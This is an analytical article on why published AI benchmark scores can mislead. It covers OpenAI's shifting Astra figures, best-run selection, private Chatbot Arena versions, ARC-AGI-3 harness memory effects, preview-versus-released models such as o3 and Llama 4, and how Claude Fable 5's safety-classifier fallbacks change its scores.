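Astra's FrontierMath score stayed at 97.6%, so its lead over Fable 5.1 doubled from 9.8 points to 19.6 and then shrank again. These percentages all fit a set of 41 problems, in which case Fable 5.1's score would have temporarily dropped by four problems and Sol's by one. The Filipino version of OpenAI's announcement gives the older Claude Fable 5 a score of 90.2%, one problem more than the 87.8% in the English version.

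OpenAI changed Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score before the launch. The draft it sent to journalists under embargo gave 98.6%, which matches ARC Prize's result at max effort. According to Forlini, the live post gave 99.99%. A later copy of the post gives 99.9%, which matches ARC Prize's result at high effort. OpenAI probably replaced the score at max effort with the highest score at any effort level. It told Forlini that adjustments between a draft and the final version are normal, pointed to ARC Prize's 99.9%, and said that the harness, the reasoning level and other factors affect results.

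Sol's 11.5% came from the reasoning level that OpenAI does not sell for Sol, so "any effort" briefly included a level that no customer could select. OpenAI considered going back to 5.5% for this reason.

Some of the other changes were small or did not favour Astra. One of its coding scores rose from 57.7% to 57.9%. On HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers, Fable 5.1 rose from 56.6% to 58.1% and Claude Opus 5 from 54.5% to 56.4%, which narrowed Astra's lead.

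At OpenAI, separate research teams calculate the scores and send them to a central team for publication. A spokesperson said that the company had made fixes so that the numbers were its "best estimate of available model performance", and also pointed to the usual noise of a few percentage points. Noise could easily explain the coding score but is a poor explanation for Fable 5.1's fall of almost 10 points. According to Forlini, OpenAI usually takes rivals' scores from published leaderboards, so an unlucky test run by OpenAI is also an unlikely cause. HealthBench is an exception, because OpenAI ran that test on the Claude models itself.

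Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who study AI at Stanford University, told Forlini that a company can rerun tests very quickly under different conditions, and that the results are "better for their marketing". They also criticised Astra's system card for saying almost nothing about the hallucination benchmark, not even how many questions it has. Without that number, nobody outside OpenAI can judge whether the halved rate was noise. Two runs of the same model could easily give 4.2% and 2% on 100 questions, but on 1,000 questions that difference would be nearly three standard errors and unlikely to be due to chance.

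Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, was less surprised. Chen said that the checkpoint, the computing allowance, the harness and the grading usually all keep changing in the last days before a launch. That would explain a change between a draft and the published post, but it explains less well why figures moved back and forth after publication. Chen would like companies that revise a score to report what changed in the test.

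The revisions went in both directions and OpenAI reversed most of them, so they are weak evidence that it set out to pick flattering numbers. But a company can bias its scores without meaning to. If staff recheck a result mainly when it looks disappointing, they will correct errors and unlucky runs that lowered their scores but miss errors and lucky runs that raised them.

### Favourable test conditions

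Outsiders can repeat a test on an open-weight model as often as they like and see how much picking the best run could raise its score. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evaluation is All You Need* with four small reasoning models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. One of the tests was AIME24, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition. With identical settings, single runs of the smallest model scored from 20.0% to 43.3%.

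The researchers' list of individual runs shows how much picking the best can inflate a score. The first five AIME24 scores were 26.7%, 23.3%, 23.3%, 26.7% and 40.0%. A developer who stopped there and published the best would have reported 40.0% for a model that averaged 31.2% over 64 runs. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, more than six times as many as AIME24, but the best of its first five scores was 47.0%, still 6.7 percentage points above the average of 40.3%.

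Averages over 64 runs were much steadier. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the whole procedure, no average moved by more than 1.4 points. They recommend that developers publish this kind of stable average instead of a peak, and they give a rule for the number of runs N:

N ≥ (z × s / ε)²

Here, s is the standard deviation between runs, ε is the margin of error the tester will accept, and z depends on the confidence level (about 1.64 for 90%). For a margin of one point at 90% confidence, the smallest model needed 93 runs on AIME24, while the largest needed 14 on GPQA Diamond.

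Some of these differences do not average out over repeated runs. AIME problems circulate in several versions that treat diagrams differently, and the choice of version changed scores by up to 3.9 points. On GPQA Diamond, the order of the answer options mattered more. Some open-source test programs always put the correct answer in position A, and the models scored higher with it there than elsewhere, mostly by more than 5 points. Moving the instructions from after the question to before it changed scores by less than 2 points.

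A model that scores high because the correct answer is always in position A will score high again on a second run. That score is worthless to users, whose questions do not come with the right answer listed first. Rerunning the test exposes lucky scores but not this kind of advantage, which readers can detect only from a full description of the test.

The paper's subtitle refers to "strategic overclaiming", and the researchers conclude that favourable setups account for part of the gains that many open-source developers report. Their experiments show how much a developer could gain by choosing the setup, but they can't show that any developer chose one to raise a score. All the models were small, and scores on the mathematics tests varied most from run to run for the smallest, so the AIME24 spread is probably wider than it would be for a leading model.

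### Private versions on Chatbot Arena

Developers can also select among versions of a model. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where visitors read replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. The site turns the votes into scores. A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the time, and one with a 17-point lead wins about 52% of the time.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies had tested many unreleased versions of their models in the Arena at once and could keep the weaker scores private. By their count, Google tested 10 private versions from January to March 2025, and Meta tested 27 shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, a rival developer that also enters models in the Arena.

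*The Leaderboard Illusion* describes an experiment in which the same model was entered twice under different names, to show that luck alone could raise a model's score. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is statistical noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that published only the 1069 would still benefit from the noise.

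The margins that Singh and colleagues give, about 21 points either way, imply a standard error of about 11 points if they are 95% intervals. Picking the better of two identical entries would then add roughly 6 points on average, and picking the best of 27 would add about 21. LMArena's simulation found a smaller gain, about 11 points for the best of 50 entries after 3,000 votes. Much of the difference is probably because the simulation used more votes, which reduces the standard error.

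Singh and colleagues' simulation gave larger gains, but the paper is inconsistent about their size. One passage gives about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and another gives about 50 points from testing 20. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the leaderboard's side, objects that the simulation mixes luck with real differences in quality. If a company tests ten versions and one is truly better, choosing it helps users, provided the company then releases it, which Meta did not do with the experimental Llama 4 it had entered. The objection is sound, so the simulated gains cannot be used as estimates of selection bias.

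LMArena also argues that the bias fades because a released model keeps collecting fresh votes. That applies to a continuously updated leaderboard, but a score in a launch announcement isn't updated, so any luck that raised it remains. Willison objected that the Arena's first replies didn't address cherry-picking, and argued that people could also have learned from the unpublished scores how well these companies were doing at building useful models. Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit each company to, for example, three versions at a time.

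### Removing the bias

The easiest remedy is to fix the setting before testing. A developer that commits to max effort for every benchmark, and publishes the scores whatever they are, cannot pick the best of several results. The whole table then describes one configuration, so readers can use it to predict what they would get at that setting. But the chosen setting may suit some benchmarks badly. If a model does best on a benchmark at medium effort, for example, its published max-effort score would understate what a well-informed customer could get.

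A developer can choose the best setting on one set of questions and measure its score on another. Luck on the first set then has no effect on the score from the second, but that score is noisier because it is based on fewer questions. If the developer in the worked example uses 50 of the 100 questions to choose, the standard error on the other 50 is 6.9 points instead of 4.9.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, tested this remedy on prompts instead of effort levels. For eleven open-weight models, they used automatic search to make shortlists of prompts for mathematics and law questions, then compared ways of reporting the result. Choosing the best prompt and scoring it on the same questions gave figures on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference, depending on subject and search method. Part of that excess is the best prompt's real advantage rather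 than luck, because the reference is a weighted average over the shortlist in which a prompt that scores 10 points higher gets only about 11% more weight.

A cleaner comparison is with their test that chose the prompt on half the questions, scored it on the other half, and averaged the result over ten random splits. Those scores were 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than those from choosing and scoring on the same questions. Luck doesn't explain all of this difference, because a prompt chosen on half as many questions will sometimes be worse. But averaging over many splits is a good way to limit the noise from dividing a small benchmark, and Zhang and colleagues' own method also uses repeated splits.

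The third remedy is to rerun the winner and publish only the score from the rerun. Averaging the two scores would leave half of the excess in place, and publishing the higher one would increase it. LMArena planned something similar in its reply to Singh and colleagues. If a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, LMArena would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 new votes.

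Rerunning a setting on the same benchmark removes the luck of the first run, but only new questions can reveal whether the setting happens to suit that benchmark's particular questions. A rerun is also fairly cheap compared with searching for the best setting. ARC Prize's six runs of Astra in the more generous harness, one at each effort level including "none", cost about $118,000 in total. One more run at high effort would have added about $19,000.

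## How the software around a model changes its score

At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness and 98.6% in another, a difference far too large to be luck. The nonprofit ARC Prize, which makes the benchmark, ran both tests on the same games. The harnesses differed mainly in what the model could remember from one move to the next.

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of puzzle games, each with several levels. According to ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the model sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and replies with one action, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal. ARC Prize publishes 25 games. The official scores come from 55 "semi-private" games, which ARC Prize sends to developers' APIs for testing but does not publish.

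The score depends on how many actions the model needs. If a human tester near the median finished a level in *h* actions and the model takes *a* actions, the model earns (*h*/*a*)² for that level, with a small bonus for beating the human. If the model takes twice as many actions, it earns 25%. Unfinished levels earn nothing, and later levels count for more. ARC Prize stops the model after five times the human number of actions, when finishing the level would earn only 4%. A harness that makes a model repeat its experiments can therefore greatly lower the score.

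### What the model remembers between moves

A language model does not retain earlier requests on its own, so before each move the harness has to supply the information the model needs about the game so far. The model then produces private reasoning followed by a visible reply. OpenAI does not show outside developers the full private reasoning, so a harness cannot copy it into the next request. It has to use a feature of OpenAI's API that retains the reasoning instead.

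Suppose a game shows a blue block, a wall with a gap and a red square. The model reasons that it may control the blue block and moves left to test this. The block moves. After each move, a harness that discards reasoning sends the model only the old board, the action and the new board. This record shows that the model moved left, but not why, so the model has to work out again which piece it controls. If it thinks of a plan that takes ten moves, it may have to work out the plan again before each one, and it may settle on a different plan halfway through.

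The model can reduce the damage by writing notes in its visible reply, which stays in the conversation. A line such as "I am the blue block, red restarts the level" will still be there on the next turn.

When Sol took the test, the official harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI calls this rolling truncation. A board has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the conversation could hold only 42 boards. One public game has a level that takes about 50 actions, so the model could lose its first observations before finishing the level, even if it played efficiently. Any notes in a deleted message are lost too, unless the model has copied them into a later one.

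In the second kind of harness, the model still has its earlier reasoning when it makes the second move, so it only needs to check its guess about the blue block against the new board. When the conversation gets too long, in a process called compaction, the model summarises the earlier part and continues from the summary. A few hundred words about the controls, the dangers and the current plan can replace dozens of boards. The freed space also helps slightly because, according to OpenAI, a fuller context window can impair performance.

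A compaction summary can omit something that matters later. OpenAI gives the example of a long debugging session in which the summary leaves out why an earlier fix failed. In September 2026 it introduced an alternative in Codex, its coding agent, that lets Astra keep notes across context windows and search the earlier text for anything missing from the notes.

### OpenAI's experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol

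GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games in July 2026. This puzzled OpenAI, because the same model had completed the video game Pokémon FireRed. After studying some of Sol's attempts, OpenAI ran the model on the 25 public games in two harnesses. Sol scored 13.3% in the official harness. In OpenAI's own harness, which retained reasoning and used compaction, it scored 38.3% and wrote about a sixth as many output tokens.

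The token count fits the explanation that the official harness made Sol repeat its work. OpenAI reports that Sol spent less time thinking before each action and followed more coherent strategies when its reasoning was retained. Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first.

The scoring rule squares efficiency, so the tripled score does not mean that Sol played three times as well. If Sol had finished the same levels in both harnesses, using about 41% fewer actions on each would have raised its score from 13.3% to 38.3%. It also finished more levels, so the gain came from both fewer actions and more levels. High scores are hard for people to reach too. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's game logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

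The 25-point gain combines the effects of both settings, so we can't tell from it how much each contributed. The harnesses also differed slightly because OpenAI set its memory limit at 175,000 tokens instead of 175,000 characters. OpenAI says the two limits are nearly the same here because most of the text consists of boards, which use about one token per character.

### GPT-6 Astra at six effort levels

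ARC Prize then ran its own comparison with Astra on the semi-private games. Its Standard harness offers the same minimal interface to every developer's model and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features that each developer designed for its own models. For Astra, these are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize published every score and cost:

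| Effort | Standard score | Standard cost | Adapter score | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Going from low to max effort raised the score by 45.2 points in the Standard harness but by only 0.6 points in the Provider Adapter. The best adapter result, 99.9%, was at high effort and came from a single run, because ARC Prize's policy is to run each configuration once. Effort probably matters less in the adapter because a model with a good memory can reuse reasoning from earlier moves. In the Standard harness, the model has to reconstruct its understanding each time, and reasoning for longer makes it more likely to succeed.

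In the Standard harness, Astra oddly scored twice as much with no reasoning as at low effort, and the 17.7-point gap is larger than chance would usually produce over 55 games. Perhaps with private reasoning switched off, the model writes more of its thinking in the visible reply, where the harness preserves it. At low effort, it might think privately and lose the result. This is a guess, but ARC Prize had noticed a related problem with earlier GPT models, which often returned an action with no notes.

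TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the adapter with no reasoning beats maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. If "none" really means that the model does no private reasoning, the adapter has no reasoning to retain. Its 61.5-point advantage at that level would then have to come from something else, most likely compaction. Remembering what happened in the game may therefore matter at least as much as remembering the reasoning about it.

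The maximum-effort run was the cheapest in both harnesses, although higher effort usually costs more. A game takes many requests, and the model reprocesses the history with each one. If longer reasoning lets it finish in fewer moves, the savings on requests can exceed the cost of the extra reasoning. In the adapter, the cost fell with each increase in effort from none to max. The pattern in the Standard harness was less regular, and its six runs cost about $240,000 in total, roughly twice the adapter's total.

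The cheapest run cost about $315 per game, and all twelve runs exceeded the $10,000 per-run limit in ARC Prize's testing policy. Strictly enforcing that limit would have made the score also depend on how far a model got before the money ran out.

ARC Prize also found that the adapter runs were about 3.66 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens on the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses. These figures leave out every game that Astra solved only with the adapter, so they describe the games that were easier for it in the Standard harness.

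These runs also show how effort and harness interact. The score falls by 60 points from the adapter at max effort to the Standard harness at medium effort. If we lower the effort first, the score falls by 0.2 points, and changing the harness accounts for the other 59.8. If we change the harness first, the score falls by 35.9 points, and lowering the effort accounts for the other 24.1. Averaging the two orders attributes about 48 points to the harness and 12 to effort.

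### Comparing Astra with older models

OpenAI's results table gives Astra 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, compared with 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. But Astra and Sol were run in different harnesses: Astra had retained reasoning and compaction, while Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW, which had repeated the comparison, later identified 62.7% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol as the like-for-like result. With neither model using OpenAI's memory features, Astra's lead shrinks from 92.1 points to 54.9, though its score is still about eight times Sol's.

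A second fair comparison would run both models in the adapter, but that requires Sol's score with it on the semi-private games. According to intenex, a commenter on Hacker News, OpenAI estimated in its announcement that Sol would score around 30% with the same harness as Astra. The footnote in a later copy of the announcement contains no such estimate. The public-set experiment makes 30% plausible, since Sol's 7.8% would rise to about 33% with the same 25-point gain, or to about 22% if multiplied by the same ratio.

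| | Standard harness | Retained reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | about 30% (estimate) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Both columns show a large improvement. With the memory features, Astra's lead is larger in percentage points (about 70) but smaller as a ratio (a little over three to one). OpenAI's results table compares the top left figure with the bottom right one, which makes the model's own progress look larger than it does in either column.

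The comparison with Opus 5 has a similar problem, because the two models' scores come from different sets of games. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.16% on the semi-private games at high effort, the only level ARC Prize had time to test. After OpenAI's July experiment, in which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, the news site The Decoder ran the headline *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. In the official harness, Sol did better on the public games than on the semi-private ones, so part of its apparent lead may come from easier games.

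ARC Prize says in its April paper that the public games are easier than the semi-private ones, but it says the opposite in its current testing policy. The early results support the paper. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scored 4.9% on the public games and about 1.5% on the semi-private ones.

Later models have scored at or near the maximum on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, all from November 2026. In March, no leading model had scored above 1%. The page gives one score per model without naming the harness, so readers cannot tell how much of this progress came from the models themselves. The 99.95% it lists for GPT-6 must be an adapter result, since Astra's best score in the Standard harness was 62.7%.

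### The dispute over standard and developer-built harnesses

When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it said that official scores would not use a harness. It wanted to measure general intelligence and argued that a future system with human-level abilities should not need outside help designed for a particular task. Human testers had also worked without training, advice or tools.

An early experiment gave ARC Prize good reason to be wary of custom harnesses. The organization hired researchers to build general harnesses using three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that such a harness contains its designers' solutions and that its success does not carry over to unfamiliar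 games. To show that a high score on the public set proves little, ARC Prize also released a program that scores 100% on it by replaying human moves.

The official test used a harness in the ordinary sense of the word, since software had to send the boards, decide what to keep and delete old messages. Those choices were simple and the same for every developer, yet they affected models differently. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), GPT and Gemini models often replied with only an action, while other models also wrote down their thoughts, so only those other models had notes to carry forward. In June 2026 ARC Prize changed the instructions to tell models explicitly that they could pass information to their next turn. It did not retest the six models that had used the old wording, because that would have cost an estimated $40,000.

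OpenAI argues that evaluations should use the same settings as its products. It trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and both ChatGPT and Codex preserve that reasoning and compact long conversations. Testers who remove those features put the model in an unfamiliar situation and then attribute the result to the model. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this argument, since a developer is most likely to investigate a harness when its own model scores badly. But the evidence for it is still good, because the two settings were not designed for ARC-AGI-3 and ARC Prize found a large effect in its own test.

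François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted much of OpenAI's argument. According to The Decoder, he distinguished harnesses built to solve the benchmark, which are still banned, from general API settings that any customer can use. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but thought it acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses separately. It had already predicted in its launch paper that the most general ideas from outside harnesses would be built into developers' own systems, and retained reasoning seems to be an example.

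General settings are hard to distinguish from special help once a harness includes tools. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, from the makers of the open-source agent toolkit Strands Agents, describes a test of Opus 5 on the 25 public games. The model could search a log of everything that had happened, write programs and run them. It wrote 734 scripts and finished every level. The toolkit is a general product, but the runner around it was written for this benchmark, and the games were public before the test. The run that scored 99.95% therefore differed from Opus 5's official run, which scored 30.16%, in its tools and games as well as its memory.

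Even a well-equipped harness that everyone agreed on would not help all models equally. When Anthropic gave its models a place to store notes while they played the card game Slay the Spire, Fable 5's performance improved three times as much as Opus 4.8's. A test without note storage would therefore understate the newer model's advantage for people whose software has that feature, while a test with it would overstate the advantage for people whose software lacks it.

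### Choosing the score that fits the use

The Standard result shows how well a model handles an unfamiliar problem with minimal support. It is also useful for comparing companies under identical conditions. A shared interface gives every model the same inputs, but it disadvantages a model trained to rely on retained reasoning more than one that habitually writes notes. ARC Prize's test can therefore rank two products in the wrong order.

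The adapter result is closer to what a person would see when giving Astra a long job in Codex, because Codex also preserves context. The match is only approximate, since Codex adds tools that ARC Prize did not provide and its newer system of searchable notes differs from the compaction in the test. Someone who asks a chat app one short question gets little from either feature because there is no earlier work to remember.

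OpenAI recommends its newer Responses API, with retained reasoning and compaction, over the older Chat Completions API. A company that builds its own software and still discards the reasoning after each step may see results closer to the Standard harness, whatever effort level it uses. For long tasks like these games, fixing the harness could help far more than raising the effort.

The software around a model also affects its score outside games. GDP.pdf is a benchmark of 100 real-world requests about PDF documents. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that Fable 5 passed 29.8% of them under the plain test conditions, 72.7% with an internal harness and 87.6% with Python tools. A customer whose app lets the model run Python may therefore get much better results than the plain score suggests, but a customer without such tools should not expect 87.6%.

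A headline score from a standard test can thus be lower than users' results, which makes the gap negative. If OpenAI had announced only Astra's best Standard result, 62.7% at maximum effort, a developer using the adapter's settings at medium effort would have beaten the headline score by 35.7 points, with 98.4% on the same games.

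## When the model tested is not the one released

A developer can test an early version of a model and sell a later one, or test the final version without the safeguards that customers get. Customers then cannot reproduce the headline score, whatever effort setting or harness they choose.

### OpenAI's o3 before and after release

In December 2024, OpenAI previewed o3, a reasoning model that it released four months later. ARC Prize tested the preview on ARC-AGI-1, its first benchmark, a set of grid puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the model scored 75.7% on 100 semi-private puzzles with six samples per puzzle. With 1,024 samples, which took about 172 times as much computation, it scored 87.5%. At the prices ARC Prize later applied, the smaller run cost about $26 per puzzle and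 the larger one $4,560. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle.

The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 41% on the semi-private puzzles at low effort and 53% at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). OpenAI confirmed that this was a different model from the preview. It accepted images as well as text, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products, which gave it different strengths and weaknesses. Customers could not get as much computation per answer as the preview had used. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the public training puzzles for ARC-AGI-1. It did not train the released model directly on them, although that model's training data probably included some, since they are freely available online.

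These changes happened together, so we cannot tell from the scores how much each one mattered. When ARC Prize published the December results, it had not tested a version of the preview without the puzzle training. The 75.7% and the 41% also come from different kinds of "low" setting. ARC Prize called the six-sample run "low compute", whereas o3's low effort setting controls how long the model reasons.

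The best comparison with the preview's 87.5% would have been o3 at high effort, but most of those requests failed or timed out. ARC Prize received answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, and 82% of those answers were correct. The score on all 100 could have been from about 30%, if every missing answer was wrong, to 93%, if every missing answer was right.

o3's 82% at high effort is probably far too high as an estimate of its score on the full set, because the 37 puzzles it answered were not a random sample. Early answers were more often correct than later ones, and the unanswered puzzles tended to be ones that models also failed with less computation. The smaller o4-mini scored 89% on the 29 puzzles it answered at high effort, but only 42% on the whole set at medium. ARC Prize kept both high-effort results off its leaderboard. At medium effort, o3 answered 93 puzzles, and ARC Prize marked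 the other seven wrong. If all seven had been right, the score would have risen only from 53% to 60%.

The model's score on Epoch AI's FrontierMath problems fell in a similar way. Crouse (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s o3* that OpenAI said in December 2024 that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems, when most rival models solved around 2%. The released model scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it the following April. OpenAI had tested a prerelease version, and Epoch AI had since changed the number of problems in the benchmark. Either change could have lowered the score, and running the released model on the old problems would have helped to separate their effects. The ARC-AGI-1 results suggest that the new problems were not the main reason, since o3 also lost more than 20 points on that benchmark, which ARC Prize had not changed.

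### A special version of Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 and let anyone download its trained parameters. In the announcement, Meta quoted a Chatbot Arena score of 1417, which came from "an experimental chat version" that it did not release. According to The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*, Meta's materials described this version as "optimized for conversationality".

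Tuning a model for conversation helps in the Arena because visitors vote for the reply they prefer. A livelier reply can win votes even if the model is no better at writing code. Meta had tried 27 private versions before the launch, so luck may have added a little to the score, but users also noticed real differences. Interconnects' *Llama 4* reports that the Arena model behaved very differently from the Maverick that other companies hosted, even with Meta's recommended system prompt.

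LMArena said that Meta's interpretation of LMArena's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". It then updated its rules and tested the released version, which placed behind older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta’s Maverick model*. The Decoder (2025) reported that the released version ranked 32nd on 12 April, but warned that score differences between models are often marginal, so losing a few points can drop a model many places. The rank shows that the released version was well behind the leaders, but is a poor measure of how much worse the model was.

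Neowin's *Llama 4 maverick* reported that a Meta executive denied the company had manipulated Llama 4 to raise its scores. Ahmad Al-Dahle of Meta attributed outsiders' trouble reproducing results to differences between cloud services, according to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*. Hosting errors can lower a model's score, as Epoch AI found when one host of gpt-oss never properly received the effort setting. But they cannot explain the Arena result, because Meta had said that the score came from a different version.

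Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times when he later left to found his own company that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had entered different models in different tests to raise the scores, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. LeCun also criticised Meta's management in the interview, and the quoted remarks don't name the benchmarks. But Meta confirmed in its announcement that it used a special version for the Arena. If the team did the same elsewhere, Llama 4's published results combined scores that no single model had achieved. A table of the best scores at any effort level has the same fault, but customers can at least switch effort levels, while nobody outside Meta could switch to the experimental Maverick.

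### One Claude model in two forms

The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports tests of the final snapshots unless it says otherwise, so the problem with o3's preview does not arise. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same trained parameters, but Anthropic screens requests to Fable 5 with additional classifiers. These separate AI systems cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of leading AI models, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers).

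When a classifier flagged a request to Fable 5 in one of Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable fallback model, answered instead, and the app notified the user. The API refused flagged requests by default, and developers had to switch on the fallback themselves.

The system card's main results table has separate columns for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but few rows contain both scores. Of the 26 rows, 15 give a score only for Mythos 5, seven only for Fable 5 and four for both. Anthropic's stated rule is that it chose which form to test "depending on context". The rows for biology and health have only Mythos 5 scores, and most of the office-work rows have only Fable 5 scores. These are the four rows with both:

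| Benchmark | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5% | 95.0% | 88.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3% | 80.0% | 69.2% |
| OSWorld-Verified | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |

According to the table's caption, Fable 5's scores include answers from Opus 4.8, which is why some are slightly lower. On Terminal-Bench, a safeguard stopped Fable 5 in 20.9% of the 445 trials, and Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of the task. If those trials had been of average difficulty and Opus 4.8 had done them from the start, the blended score would have been about 0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7 = 86.9%. The actual score was 2.6 points lower. Perhaps the diverted tasks were harder than average for Opus 4.8, or it had trouble continuing work Fable 5 had begun. With 445 trials, the difference could also easily be due to chance.

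Readers have to guess Fable 5's score in the rows that omit it. R&D World reprinted part of the table with an asterisk in place of each missing score, explaining that Fable 5 "effectively matches" Mythos 5 there. This is a reasonable approximation for Humanity's Last Exam. Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in Artificial Analysis' test, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch. Without tools, Mythos 5 scored 59.0% and Opus 4.8 scored 49.8%, so sending 9% of typical questions to Opus 4.8 would lower the score by less than a point.

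The same assumption would be a bad one for biology. On the hard questions in BioMysteryBench, Mythos 5 scored 46.1% and Opus 4.8 scored 40%. At launch, Fable 5 sent most biology requests to Opus 4.8, so its score would probably have been closer to 40%.

### Three ways to score a diverted task

A tester who finds that a safeguard has diverted a task can count it as a failure, accept the fallback model's answer, or leave the task out. Let d be the share of tasks diverted, A the chosen model's success rate on the tasks it does alone, and F the success rate on the diverted tasks when the fallback model helps. The three scores are then

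- counted as failures: (1 − d) × A
- with the fallback's answers: (1 − d) × A + d × F
- diverted tasks left out: A

The choice can matter more than the difference between two generations of models. *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), by the independent benchmarking company Vals AI, gives enough detail to calculate all three scores for Fable 5's successor. On the benchmark Vals AI lists as SRE Bench, a fallback model helped with 195 of 262 tasks. The published percentages imply 60 successes, 28 of them without help. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a fallback model helped with 23 of 267 tasks.

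| Benchmark | Counted as failures | With fallback | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE Bench | 10.7% | 22.9% | 41.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 79.0% | 85.0% | 86.5% |

The figures in the last column are calculated from Vals AI's counts. On SRE Bench, the highest score is nearly four times the lowest, although all three scores come from the same run.

Counting diverted tasks as failures is the right rule for a developer who uses the API without switching on the fallback, or for a product that simply refuses. For someone using Anthropic's apps, the score with fallback answers is the better guide, since the apps switch models automatically. But that score combines two models, and the weaker one may supply many of the correct answers. When Vals AI tested the original Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, the score was 93.18% with fallback answers and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures, so Opus 4.8 supplied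 about two-fifths of the correct answers in the higher score.

On GPQA Diamond, those diversions lowered the score only slightly when the fallback was switched on. Mythos 5 scored 94.1% in Anthropic's own test, less than a point above the blended result, because Opus 4.8 is also very good at these questions. The loss depends on how far the fallback model lags behind in a given field, so it would be larger on ExploitBench, where Mythos 5 scored 78% and Opus 4.8 scored 40%, according to The Decoder.

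Leaving out the diverted tasks is the best way to study Fable's own ability, but the remaining tasks are not a random sample. Classifiers divert tasks by topic, so the remaining ones may be easier or harder than the rest. The 41.8% score on SRE Bench covers only 67 of the 262 tasks, so it has the same weakness as o3's 82% on 37 puzzles. A fair comparison with another model must score both models on the same remaining tasks.

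Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long computer tasks, reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. It passed 22.8% of those it completed by itself, compared with 23.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. A tester had to search the logs to identify those tasks, because Anthropic's Claude Code harness recorded each switch to another model in a separate entry, not in the answer.

Sometimes no tasks are left to score once the blocked ones are excluded. In ProgramBench, a model has to rebuild a program from its compiled form, which is the kind of work Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers block. Anthropic reported scores of 84–93% for Mythos 5, depending on how many sessions the model had for each task, but no separate score for Fable 5.

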